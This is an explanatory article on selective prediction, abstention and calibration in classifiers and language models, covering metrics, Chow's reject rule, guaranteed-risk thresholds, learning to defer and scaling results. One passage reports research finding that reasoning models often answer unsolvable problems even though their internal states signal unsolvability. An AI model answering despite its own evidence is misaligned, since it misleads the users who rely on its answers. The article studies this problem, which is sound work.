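# Why selective prediction and abstention lag accuracy as models scale

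## What accuracy, calibration and abstention measure

Selective prediction makes a system more reliable by letting it leave some questions unanswered. The system answers when its answer is likely enough to be right. Otherwise it abstains, for example by saying "I don't know", or defers, passing the question to a person or a stronger model. The idea comes from pattern recognition in the 1950s, and it matters more now that language models can produce a fluent reply to almost any question.

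Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of a model that should have declined to answer. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The disagreement among the answers could have served as a warning, but nothing in the system compared them before replying.

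Language models have become much more accurate as they have grown, but a common claim is that their ability to decline to answer has not kept up. Whether that is true depends a lot on what one measures, because accuracy, calibration and good abstention are separate properties, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

### What grows when a model grows

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for the next piece of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts; DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion. Pretraining sets them by having the network predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence as fine-tuning on example responses, then optimisation on human preferences, then, more recently,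 rewards for answers that a program can check. A reasoning model is one that post-training has taught to write out a long chain of thought before its final answer.

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in a model, as when Kirichenko and colleagues compare versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion. It can also mean training compute, the total arithmetic used in training, which rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. A third meaning is the amount of computation used to answer a question. Kirichenko and colleagues vary how many tokens (word fragments) a reasoning model may use in its chain of thought, while *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of separate answers sampled for each question. People also often use "scale" loosely for newer generations of models, in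 which size, data and post-training have all changed at once.

A result about accuracy, calibration or abstention is little evidence about the other two, and even a deliberate comparison of model sizes can mix the effect of size with that of training. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) trained models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to choose among listed options, using the same 13 million decisions for each. But they trained the smallest with a simpler objective than the other two, so only the comparison between the 2 and 4 billion parameter models isolates the effect of size.

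### Coverage, selective risk and ranking

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system gets right. Once a system may abstain, two more numbers are needed. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, define a selective classifier as a pair: a classifier $f$, and a selection function $g$ that equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it rejects the question. With $\ell$ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

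$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, express the same measures using counts. If a system answers $C$ of $N$ questions correctly and $E$ incorrectly, and abstains on the rest, its coverage is $(C+E)/N$ and its selective risk is $E/(C+E)$. Neither number is very informative alone. A system that always abstains has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined.

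In practice $g$ usually comes from a confidence score and a threshold: answer if the score is above the threshold, abstain if not. The score can be any number that ranks answers, such as the probability the model assigns to its answer, a percentage it states in words, or the agreement among repeated samples. (Where the threshold should sit depends on how much worse an error is than no answer.)

Suppose a small model and a large model each take a ten-question test, and we rank each model's answers from most to least confident. The small model gets five right, with errors at ranks 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The large model gets eight right, with errors at ranks 3 and 7. The table shows the selective risk if each model answers only down to a given rank.

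| Answers down to rank | Coverage | Small model at this rank | Small model's selective risk | Large model at this rank | Large model's selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | right | 0.00 | right | 0.00 |
| 2 | 20% | right | 0.00 | right | 0.00 |
| 3 | 30% | right | 0.00 | wrong | 0.33 |
| 4 | 40% | wrong | 0.25 | right | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50% | right | 0.20 | right | 0.20 |
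| 6 | 60% | right | 0.17 | right | 0.17 |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | 0.29 | wrong | 0.29 |
| 8 | 80% | wrong | 0.38 | right | 0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | wrong | 0.44 | right | 0.22 |
| 10 | 100% | wrong | 0.50 | right | 0.20 |

Each model is 80% right on the half of the test where its confidence is highest. That is a big improvement on the small model's 50% for the whole test, but the large model was already 80% right on the whole test, so abstaining on the other half discards four correct answers without raising its accuracy. If an application tolerates no errors, the small model can answer three questions and the large model only two, although the large model is right on eight.

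The usual measure of this difference is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Del and colleagues describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination. The small model has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Its right answers at ranks 1, 2 and 3 are above all five errors, and those at ranks 5 and 6 are above four each, so 23 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.92. The large model has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. Two right answers rank above the error at rank 3 and five rank above the error at rank 7, so its AUROC is 7/16, or 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

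Ten questions are far too few for a real test. If the large model's error at rank 3 had been at rank 10 instead, its AUROC would have been 0.88. Even in larger tests, errors become scarce as accuracy approaches 100%, so estimates of how well a model ranks them become noisy. A drop in AUROC on a nearly solved benchmark may be caused by a handful of questions.

### Calibration

Discrimination concerns only the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their values. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

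$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

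Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. The best possible score is zero.

Suppose the two earlier models both have an average confidence of 90% on their top five answers and 70% on their bottom five, and each half is treated as a bin. The large model gets four of five right in each half, so its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.10 in both bins and its ECE is 0.10. The small model gets four of the top five right but only one of the bottom five, so the differences are 0.10 and 0.50 and its ECE is 0.30. The large model is better by this measure, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to leave out. Its ECE would have been zero if it had given every answer 80% confidence.

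Conversely, halving every confidence score ruins calibration but keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. This is why bad calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. Held-out questions with known answers can be used to rescale the scores, but no rescaling that keeps their order can improve the ranking. Del and colleagues chose AUROC over ECE for a similar reason: the percentages models state are often off-scale, and agreement among a few samples comes only in coarse steps.

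### The risk–coverage curve and its area

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the risk columns of the table give the curves for the two models. The curves coincide from 40% to 70% coverage, so someone who needed about half the questions answered would see no difference between the models.

The area under this curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number. For a finite test it is the average of the selective risks, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a 2021 paper on these measures, interprets as the expected risk at a target coverage chosen uniformly at random. Lower is better. Averaging the table's columns gives 0.222 for the small model and 0.191 for the large one. The large model has the better AURC because it makes fewer errors overall, even though its confidence score ranks answers no better than chance.

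Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the area that the best possible ranking would have given. With an error rate of $r$ on $n$ questions, the best ranking puts all $rn$ errors last, and its area is

$$\text{AURC}^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{rn} \frac{i}{n(1-r)+i} \;\approx\; r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

The excess area, E-AURC, is the area left after subtracting the best possible area. Using the exact sum, the best area is 0.177 for the small model and 0.031 for the large one, which leaves E-AURCs of 0.045 and 0.160. The small model does much better on this measure.

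The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but it removes only part of it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) collects earlier demonstrations that E-AURC still depends on overall accuracy. Rejecting answers at random leaves the expected risk at the overall error rate whatever the coverage, so on the ten questions random ranking has an expected AURC of 0.5 for the small model and 0.2 for the large one. Subtracting the best possible AURC gives random ranking an E-AURC of 0.323 at 50% accuracy but 0.169 at 80%, so a model can lower its E-AURC just by making fewer mistakes. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from their mass spectra, divides E-AURC by the gap between the random and best AURC, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. On the ten questions, this relative measure is 0.14 for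 the small model and 0.95 for the large one.

The choice of metric affects how real models compare. As Yan and Guo's decision-only models grew from 0.8 to 2 to 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.1% to 86.0%. Calibration over the whole benchmark got worse, with ECE rising from 0.27% to 0.64% to 1.00%, but E-AURC improved, falling from 1.89% to 1.75% to 1.48%. Yan and Guo conclude that the 4-billion model is the best of the three for deferral by threshold despite its higher ECE. That conclusion holds up, though ranking improved less than the fall in E-AURC suggests. Converted to the relative version, the E-AURC figures are roughly 0.123, 0.120 and 0.114, so most of the fall came with the rise in accuracy.

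The smallest model's low ECE is also partly a result of pooling questions from different subjects. Yan and Guo found that the model was overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, so the errors cancelled in the shared bins. Within each of the four subject areas, its ECE was between 1.1% and 4.0%.

AUROC mixes the quality of a model's self-assessment with its performance on the task itself, as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of how models assess their own performance. Psychologists have a measure meant to separate the two, the M-ratio, which compares how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones with how well the subject does the underlying task. It generally requires a constrained answer format such as multiple choice, so it does not extend easily to free text. For most of the evidence on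 language models, only AUROC and the risk–coverage measures are available.

### Knowledge, score and policy

A model can give a wrong answer instead of declining for three reasons. It may lack the knowledge, its confidence score may fail to rank the wrong answer low, or its policy (the rule or habit that turns confidence into answering or abstaining) may fail to use a good score. In the birthday case, the model lacked the knowledge and had a bad policy. The score is harder to judge from three samples, but all three answers differed, which is the lowest agreement possible.

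Terven and colleagues likewise distinguish between learning a more informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold to it. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction, borrowed from psychology, between monitoring (judging how well one is doing) and control (acting on that judgment).

A model's confidence scores can separate its right answers from its wrong ones well even when its decisions to abstain raise its accuracy only a little. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It got 63.7% right. The probabilities it assigned to its answers, adjusted on separate questions, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. When the same questions included a fifth option, to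 abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, about five points higher than when it had to answer them all.

A plain threshold on the score should have done much better. With 637 right answers, 363 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.90, the wrong answer scores higher in about 23,100 right–wrong pairs. Suppose the 434 most confident answers include $k$ errors. Each of those errors then outranks the $203 + k$ right answers below the threshold, so $k(203+k)$ cannot exceed 23,100, and $k$ is at most 81. At least 81% of the 434 answers would therefore have been right, compared with 69.1% for GPT-4o at the same coverage.

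Some of that gap may come from changed answers rather than the policy. The second prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and in 18% of cases the highest-ranked option differed from GPT-4o's earlier choice. Still, a researcher who looked only at the abstentions would have concluded that GPT-4o was poor at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones, while one who looked only at the AUROC would have concluded the opposite.

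A larger model that has learned more facts ought to abstain less often. Its abstention policy has got worse only if it now answers a larger share of the questions it would get wrong. The "hallucination rate" in the AA-Omniscience test roughly measures this share.

### Two reasons to abstain

A model may need to abstain because it might not know the right answer, as in the cases so far, or because the question has no definite answer for anyone. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who reports a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so even a model that knew everything about prednisone would have to ask.

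Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, sort the grounds for abstaining into the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The last covers refusals of harmful requests, which are a separate subject. Kirichenko and colleagues divide the cases in their benchmark more finely:

- questions with no agreed answer;
- false premises;
- events too recent for the training data;
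- matters of personal opinion;
- missing context, as with the dog;
- unclear intent.

The recent events are a borderline case, since the answer exists and it is the model that cannot have it.

Questions without an answer need different measures, because any definite reply to them is an error. Kirichenko and colleagues report abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. They use precision, the share of abstentions that were called for, to check whether models decline too much. A model counts as abstaining if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. Another language model judges the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

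A model that abstains well when it lacks knowledge may not abstain well when the query itself is the problem, or vice versa. Wen and colleagues point out that confidence in a response does not easily capture whether the query is answerable at all. If a query asks for a dog's dose without giving its weight, a model may put nearly all its probability on one dose because its answer assumes a typical weight. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also provides some evidence from models' internal activations. It found separate, partially overlapping directions that control abstention for problems with the query and for gaps in knowledge. The experiments covered only two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters.

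Unanswerable questions can also expose a failure in a model's policy for when to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states carry information about whether a problem is solvable, but that the models often answer the unsolvable ones anyway.

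## The reject option in classifiers, 1957 to 2020

The standard rule for setting an abstention threshold comes from work on machines that read business documents. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on recognizing numerals printed in magnetic ink. Worn printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character and leave it for a second scan or a human inspector. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

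### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $d$. For an input $x$, let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the probability of the most likely label. A classifier that gives this label is wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}(x)$, so that is also the expected cost of answering. Rejecting costs $d$ whatever the true label is. The classifier should therefore reject whenever

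$$1 - p_{\max}(x) > d, \qquad \text{that is, whenever} \qquad p_{\max}(x) < 1 - d.$$

No other rule has a lower expected cost, because this one takes the cheaper option for every input separately.

With $d = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.8. If a smudged character is a 7 with probability 0.75 and a 1 with probability 0.25, answering "7" has an expected loss of 0.25 and rejecting has a loss of 0.20, so the machine should reject. If the probability of a 7 is 0.85, the expected loss from answering is 0.15, so the machine should answer. With $k$ labels, the most likely one always has a probability of at least $1/k$, so the option to reject is useless once $d$ reaches $1 - 1/k$, which for two labels is 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip.

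Which of two models is better can depend on $d$, the penalty for a rejection as a fraction of the penalty for an error. In the ten-question example above, with the best cut-off for each model chosen in hindsight, the small model does best at $d = 0.2$ by answering three questions and rejecting seven, for a total penalty of 1.4. The large model does best by answering two and rejecting eight, for a total of 1.6. At $d = 0.5$, the large model does best by answering everything, for a total of 2.0, while the small model's lowest possible total is 3.0. The large model has the lower total when $d$ is above about 0.29.

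Chow's 1970 paper shows that $d$ is also the rate at which further rejections reduce errors. If the rejection rate changes smoothly with the threshold, then at the best threshold for $d = 0.2$, rejecting a further 1% of inputs lowers the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. The classifier therefore rejects five more inputs for each further error it avoids, including four it would have classified correctly. As the error rate falls, avoiding each further error requires more rejections.

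The same paper also shows that someone who knows the true probabilities can work out the error rate without any correct labels. Each accepted input contributes an error with probability $1 - p_{\max}(x)$, so adding these probabilities gives the expected number of errors. This would avoid checking answers, which takes the most work in testing. But in a 1972 paper that Agrawala also reprinted, Fukunaga and Kessell found that the method underestimates the error rate when the probabilities come from a model fitted to a limited sample, which means the fitted models were overconfident.

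### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow's rule is optimal only for exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to know in practice. The actual requirement is a little weaker, because the classifier only has to place each probability on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that at $d = 0.2$, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8. A classifier can be trained to make that decision directly, without estimating the probabilities.

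Errors that put inputs on the wrong side of the threshold matter, and moving a single threshold may not fix them. Suppose a classifier gives its "cat" answers a confidence of 0.85 when 70% of them are right, and its "dog" answers 0.75 when 90% are right. A threshold of 0.8 accepts the less accurate cat answers and rejects the more accurate dog answers, and no other single threshold does the reverse. A separate threshold for each label solves the problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed this remedy after showing that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Separate thresholds can be seen as a very simple learned rejector, since they use the predicted label, which the confidence score has failed to take into account.

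### Selective classification

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a classifier can achieve when the probabilities are unknown and it must learn from a finite sample. The definitions of coverage and selective risk given earlier, for a classifier $f$ with a selection function $g$, come from this paper. Unlike Chow, they assume that some rule in the learner's set labels every input correctly, so the true probability of a label is either 0 or 1. Chow's rule would then never reject, and the only reason to abstain is that the learner hasn't seen enough examples to know which rule is right.

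El-Yaniv and Wiener's method for this case keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only where all of those rules agree. Suppose the task is to find the length above which a part fails, and the longest part that passed was 5 cm while the shortest that failed was 7 cm. Every cut-off between 5 and 7 cm fits the data, so the classifier answers "passes" up to 5 cm, "fails" from 7 cm, and abstains in between. It can never be wrong, because the true cut-off is one of those it kept. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other method that guarantees zero error can have higher coverage.

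The share of inputs a classifier can answer while being certain of making no errors depends on how many rules the learner started with. For a finite set of rules, the rejected share shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$ as the number of training examples $m$ grows. For infinite sets there is no such general guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which a linear classifier must reject everything to be certain of making no errors, but they also prove coverage guarantees for some more ordinary distributions, such as mixtures of bell-shaped clusters.

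They also note that the usual practice, thresholding the classifier's own soft scores, does not give the best selection function here. A point can be far from the boundary of the rule the learner picked even though another equally good rule classifies it differently. In a 2011 follow-up, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv dropped the assumption that a perfect rule exists. The exact method was too hard to compute, so they tested an approximation using support vector machines, a standard classifier that fits a boundary between classes. It consistently did better than rejecting the points closest to the boundary, which is early evidence that a rejector can use information missing from the usual confidence score.

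### Thresholds with a guaranteed risk

In many applications, the cost of rejection is hard to specify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. It can be easier to set an acceptable error rate and maximize coverage. *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* proves that the two formulations have the same class of optimal strategies, which reject inputs whose expected loss is too high, but setting an error rate allows a useful kind of guarantee in practice.

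Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a network that is already trained and any score that ranks its answers. They need a set of labelled examples that played no part in training the network. For a given threshold, they count the accepted examples $n$ and the errors $e$ among them, then find the largest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors. This is the value $b$ that solves

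$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of $e$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers if the true error rate is $b$. The chance of drawing a sample for which the true selective risk exceeds $b$ is then at most $\delta$.

With no errors the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. For 300 accepted answers and $\delta = 0.05$,

$$b = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

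so 300 accepted answers without an error bound the risk at about 1% with 95% confidence. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. To get down to 0.1% one would need about 3,000 accepted answers with no errors, which is a lot of checking for most specialised tasks.

These figures hold for a threshold fixed in advance. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best is likely to pick one that did well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds, which takes about $\log_2 m$ steps for $m$ labelled examples, and divide $\delta$ equally among the steps. With 1,000 examples there are ten steps, so $\delta$ falls from 0.05 to 0.005 for each step. The bound for 300 accepted answers without an error then rises from 1% to about 1.75%, and returning it to 1% takes 528 error-free answers.

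They tested the method on image classification with $\delta = 0.001$, using the network's highest output as the score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method could guarantee an error rate below 1% for a network with 93.5% accuracy while the network answered on 79% of the test images. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is much harder. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that two networks could answer at each guaranteed error rate, counting only the first guess.

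| Guaranteed error rate | VGG-16 coverage | ResNet-50 coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 23% | 26% |
| 5% | 43% | 49% |
| 10% | 60% | 65% |
| 15% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 82% | 87% |
| 25% | 91% | 96% |

The measured error never exceeded the computed bound in any of these tests. ResNet-50, the more accurate network, also had higher coverage at every level, so in this comparison accuracy and selective prediction improved together. (Two networks are not a trend, and they differ in design as well as accuracy.)

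The guarantee does not require calibrated scores, or even good ones. If a score ranks answers badly, the procedure accepts very few of them, which lowers coverage, or reports that it cannot meet the target. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores: the network's highest output, and a more elaborate score based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

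The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted answers. A classifier can meet a 1% error bound overall and still be wrong on 10% of the answers it gives about a rare class.

### Is the rejector a separate thing to learn?

The 2017 method adds a threshold for abstaining only after the network has been trained to classify. This first raised the question of whether a threshold is enough or whether models need separate training to learn when to abstain. The same question comes up again with language models.

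A classifier that has the true class probabilities doesn't need a separately trained rejector, because Chow's rule is optimal and only compares the highest probability with $1 - d$. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) show that thresholding confidence may not be optimal when the classifier has a limited form. They train two functions: a predictor $h$, whose sign gives one of two labels, and a rejector $r$, which may come from a different family. The system rejects when $r(x) \le 0$. Confidence-based rejection is the special case $r(x) = |h(x)| - \gamma$, which rejects inputs whose scores are within $\gamma$ of the predictor's boundary.

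Their one-dimensional counterexample can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The label is always plus above 5 and always minus between 3 and 5. Below 3, it is minus 60% of the time and plus 40%. The predictor can only cut the line at one point, and its best cut is at 5. It is then wrong only on the 40% of inputs below 3 that are labeled plus.

With a rejection cost of 0.2, the system should reject everything below 3, which gives an average loss of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per input, compared with 0.12 for never rejecting. But the inputs below 3 are farther from the cut than those between 3 and 5, so they get higher confidence scores when confidence is based on distance. With the cut at 5, no rejection band around it brings the loss below 0.12. Moving the cut to suit the band lowers the loss only to 0.10, by rejecting everything below 5. A separate rejector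 with its threshold at 3 achieves the full reduction to 0.06.

Cortes and colleagues then derived training methods that fit both functions together, and reported notable improvements over the best existing confidence-based algorithm. Their bound on how far performance on new data can fall short of performance on the training sample includes a term for the rejector's complexity as well as one for the predictor's. A very flexible rejector may therefore need a lot of data to be useful.

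It is debatable how strongly this example supports treating abstention as a separate skill. A model that could represent the true probabilities would give 0.6 to the inputs below 3, and a plain threshold of 0.8 would reject exactly those. The separate rejector helps because the predictor's score is bad, so one could reasonably conclude that the score should be fixed. But every real model is limited in some way, and a small rejector can be much easier to train than a predictor whose score is right everywhere.

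Geifman and El-Yaniv had named the joint training of $f$ and $g$ as the most challenging open problem in their 2017 paper, and they took it up in *SelectiveNet* (2019). SelectiveNet is a single network whose main body feeds three outputs. One gives the predicted label $f(x)$. Another gives a selection value $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the system answers only if this is above 0.5. A third, $h(x)$, also makes predictions, but only matters during training. For a target coverage $c$, training minimises

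$$\alpha\Bigl[\hat{r}(f,g) + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\, c - \hat{\phi}(g)\bigr)^2\Bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{r}(h),$$

where $\hat{r}(f,g)$ is the selective risk on the training data, $\hat{\phi}(g)$ is the average selection value, $\hat{r}(h)$ is the ordinary loss of the auxiliary output on all examples, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights. The squared term penalises the network for answering less often than the target. Without it, the network could reduce its risk by selecting only a few easy examples.

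The auxiliary output is meant to keep selection from interfering with learning. According to *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a network without it focuses on the fraction $c$ of the training examples before it has learned good low-level features, and then overfits to them. Joint training differs from adding a threshold to a finished classifier because the target coverage affects what the network learns about the task. This also makes results harder to interpret, since a jointly trained system that beats a threshold may have a better selection function or simply a better classifier on the selected inputs.

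### Learning to defer

Chow's rejection cost $d$ is the same for every input. But if the system passes rejected inputs to a person, the real cost of each rejection depends partly on how likely the person is to get that input wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this problem learning to defer. They trained a model together with its deferral decision, taking account of what the human decision-maker would do with each case. In simulations with inconsistent or biased decision-makers, this could make the combined system more accurate and fairer than a model that ignored the human's weaknesses.

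If model errors and human errors both cost 1 and asking the human is free, the optimal rule is to defer whenever

$$P(\text{human is right} \mid x) > p_{\max}(x).$$

If the model's best label for an X-ray has a probability of 0.7 but radiologists get such images right only 60% of the time, the model should answer. It should defer on another X-ray where its best label has a probability of 0.9 but radiologists are right 97% of the time. Chow's rule with $d = 0.2$ would do the opposite in both cases. The two rules coincide when the radiologist is equally accurate on every image, with an accuracy of 0.8 corresponding to $d = 0.2$.

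Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a simple way to train for this rule. They add "defer" to the list of labels as one more class. For an example with true label $y$ on which the human answered $m$, the loss is

$$-\log q_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x),$$

where $q$ is the model's output distribution over the labels and "defer". The first term rewards probability on the right label, and the second rewards probability on "defer" whenever the human was right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the output for each label becomes proportional to that label's true probability, and the output for "defer" becomes proportional to the human's probability of being right. Choosing the largest output then follows the optimal rule.

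This argument for separate training is stronger than the one based on limited predictors. Even perfect probabilities for every label are not enough to decide correctly when to defer, because the decision also depends on when the human is right. A model can learn that only from examples of the human's answers. The argument applies to deferral but has little bearing on plain abstention, which doesn't depend on anyone else's ability.

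### What the theory assumes

The results above mostly concern a fixed set of labels, such as the ten possible answers of a digit reader. A language model can word the same right answer in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is not the probability that the answer is right. This makes it harder to find a suitable score for free text. The definitions of coverage and selective risk need only a judgment of whether each answer is correct, so *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) can use the 2017 definition for language models unchanged.

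Chow's rule also needs a known cost of rejection, which can be a design choice. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model with 1 for success, $c$ for falling back to a safe option and 0 for an error, which is Chow's problem with $d = 1 - c$. But a general-purpose assistant gets questions about both film trivia and drug doses, and no single $d$ suits both. The guaranteed-risk method has someone choose an error rate instead of a cost, which has the same difficulty.

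Finally, the guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the labelled examples used to set the threshold. Suppose the error rate among accepted answers is 0.5% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones. If hard questions account for 5% of the accepted answers in the labelled examples, the selective risk is just under 1%. If users then send more hard questions and that share rises to 30%, the risk rises to about 3.4%, even though the model and threshold are unchanged.

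## Larger classifiers and their confidence, 2017 to 2025

Image classifiers gave the first evidence of how confidence changes as neural networks grow. A 2005 study had found that networks usually produced well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two labels. Networks became much deeper and more accurate over the next decade, and in 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the newer ones were badly overconfident. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

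Those two networks differ in design as well as size, so Guo and colleagues also trained ResNets that differed only in the number of layers or in the number of filters per layer. ECE grew substantially as either number increased. Weaker penalties on large parameters also made calibration worse.

Their explanation starts from the training loss, which for each image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right label. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the network already classified the image correctly. A large network can classify nearly all its training images correctly, after which it can reduce the loss mainly by becoming more confident. On new images this confidence is partly unjustified. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the loss on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's calibration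 worsened as its accuracy improved.

### Temperature scaling

The remedy that worked best was very simple. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, known as a logit, for each label $k$, and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ first, so the confidence becomes

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

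A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues chose the $T$ that gave the lowest loss on held-out images, which took a fraction of a second.

Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and LeNet's from 4.9% to 2.0%. After the correction, the larger network was better calibrated. More flexible corrections usually did no better. One that fitted a full matrix to the logits, with about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, overfitted the held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5%. Most of the miscalibration seems to have been general overconfidence, which a single parameter can correct. Temperature scaling is still in use, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it as the simplest and most effective correction for a trained classifier.

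It does nothing for ranking when there are two labels. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the larger and the smaller logit, the confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}},$$

which increases with $\Delta$ for every positive $T$. An image with a larger $\Delta$ therefore comes before one with a smaller $\Delta$ at any temperature. Take three images with differences of 4, 2 and 1. At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73, and at $T = 2$ they are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.62. The order is the same, so the AUROC and the whole risk–coverage curve are too.

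The correction can still change which images a system classifies. Under Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the system would classify two of these images at $T = 1$ but only one at $T = 2$. Calibration matters when the threshold comes from a stated cost, but with two labels it makes no difference if the threshold comes from counting errors on held-out examples, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method.

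### Newer architectures

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 models from 16 families and found that calibration did not generally get worse as classifiers improved, although the 2017 results had suggested it would. Some of the newest families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, even before any correction. Vision transformers (ViTs), which process images with a design originally made for language, were among the best.

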